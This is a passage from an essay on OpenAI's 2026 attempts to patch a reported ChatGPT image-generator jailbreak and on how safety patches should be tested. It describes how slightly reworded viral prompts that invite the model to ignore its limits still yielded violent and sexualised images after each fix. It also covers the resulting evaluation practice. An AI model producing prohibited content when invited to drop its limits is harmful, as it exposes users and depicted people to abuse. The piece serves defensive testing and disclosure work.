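OpenAI's attempts to repair ChatGPT's image generator in 2026 show how a patch can stop a reported prompt without stopping the failure. In early May, Mindgard changed a word or two in a prompt that many people were sharing for its odd results. ChatGPT responded with realistic images of sexual violence and severe injuries. The changed prompt asked for neither, but Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* acknowledges that the prompt invited the model to work without its usual limits. As in Grok's case, the user left the choice open and the model produced something prohibited. The invitation to ignore limits also makes it hard to agree with Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, who called the instruction "perfectly innocent-looking".

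Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. The original prompt then stopped working, so Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI tried to block it, but they easily got round the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company took further action and said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The researchers made further small changes to the prompt and still got disturbing images. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* includes a redacted example that, according to its caption, dates from after OpenAI's announcement. Mindgard reported in July that minor variations still worked.

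Mindgard concludes that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier and had not changed the model's underlying tendency. That fits the pattern, but OpenAI has not described the repair in that detail, and retraining on too few examples could have produced the same result. OpenAI says it has several layers of protection that should keep prohibited images from reaching users. A check on the finished image should not depend on how the user worded the prompt. If one was running, it missed these images, and improving it might have helped more than another block on prompt wording.

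OpenAI had a similar problem with an earlier report. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to produce sexualised images of real people. Mindgard found the method on 1 January and disclosed it on 28 January. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers later showed the BBC a new image they had made with a different method.

A narrow block is still worth having because most people who copy a viral prompt will not experiment with the wording. It protects many users while the developer works on a better fix. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert who was not involved in Mindgard's research, told the BBC that safeguards and attacks improve in response to each other, and called the companies' task "mountainous". Small changes to a known prompt are the easiest variations to anticipate, and OpenAI could have generated hundreds of them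 before announcing the repair, though it could not reasonably be expected to anticipate every variation.

### What a patch should pass

The first check uses variations that the patch's builders have not seen. These should differ in wording, language and subject, because a patch that recognises one phrase may miss the same invitation in other words. Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that a model can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Their trained Llama model, in the version checked by software, gave safe replies to 98.8% of attacks built from harmful requests that were new to it but came from the same source as its training requests. On MHJ, a collection of conversations by human attackers, the figure was 58.5%.

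A patch should also hold in long conversations. One that depends on an instruction at the start of the text could pass every short test but weaken in longer conversations. The tests should put the invitation at several points, including after the chatbot has disclosed its system prompt and after it has given prohibited content. Short tests are cheaper and easier to run, and even careful researchers limit length. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, they cut the longest to 20,000 tokens.

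Some of the testers should know how the defence works. Anthropic explained the design of its 2025 system to the people it paid to attack it. The choice of testers also matters. According to the 2026 paper, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. For soft elicitation, testers also need to be free to report anything dangerous the chatbot produces, whereas Anthropic paid for answers to fixed questions.

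To measure over-refusal, the developer needs two kinds of harmless conversations. A random sample of real traffic shows how often ordinary users will notice the patch. Conversations that closely resemble the harmful ones show whether the patched chatbot can tell the two apart. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) describes how a model can create this second kind by rewriting a harmful conversation as a safe one, for example about defence or risk assessment, while keeping the topic, vocabulary and number of turns. If the kitchen goods shop's patch stops the chatbot from mentioning the new kettle but also from explaining how to descale an old one, the second kind of test will reveal the mistake.

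The developer has to run all of this on the finished product. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but a mistake in the surrounding software then let up to 128 more tokens reach the user, enough for several sentences of instructions. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the mistake.

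Before seeing the results, the developer should set limits on how often the chatbot may still offer or produce prohibited content on the unseen variations, and on how much more often it may refuse harmless requests. The second limit is necessary because a chatbot that refuses everything would meet the first. The limits can differ by subject, since a developer might accept more wrongly refused questions about nerve agents than about household cleaning.

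The tests are worth keeping after the patch passes. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April 2026, says the core safeguards have the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions. Building on tested safeguards is sensible, but a gap in the foundations can carry over to the new version. Rerunning the tests from old reports before each release would show whether this has happened.
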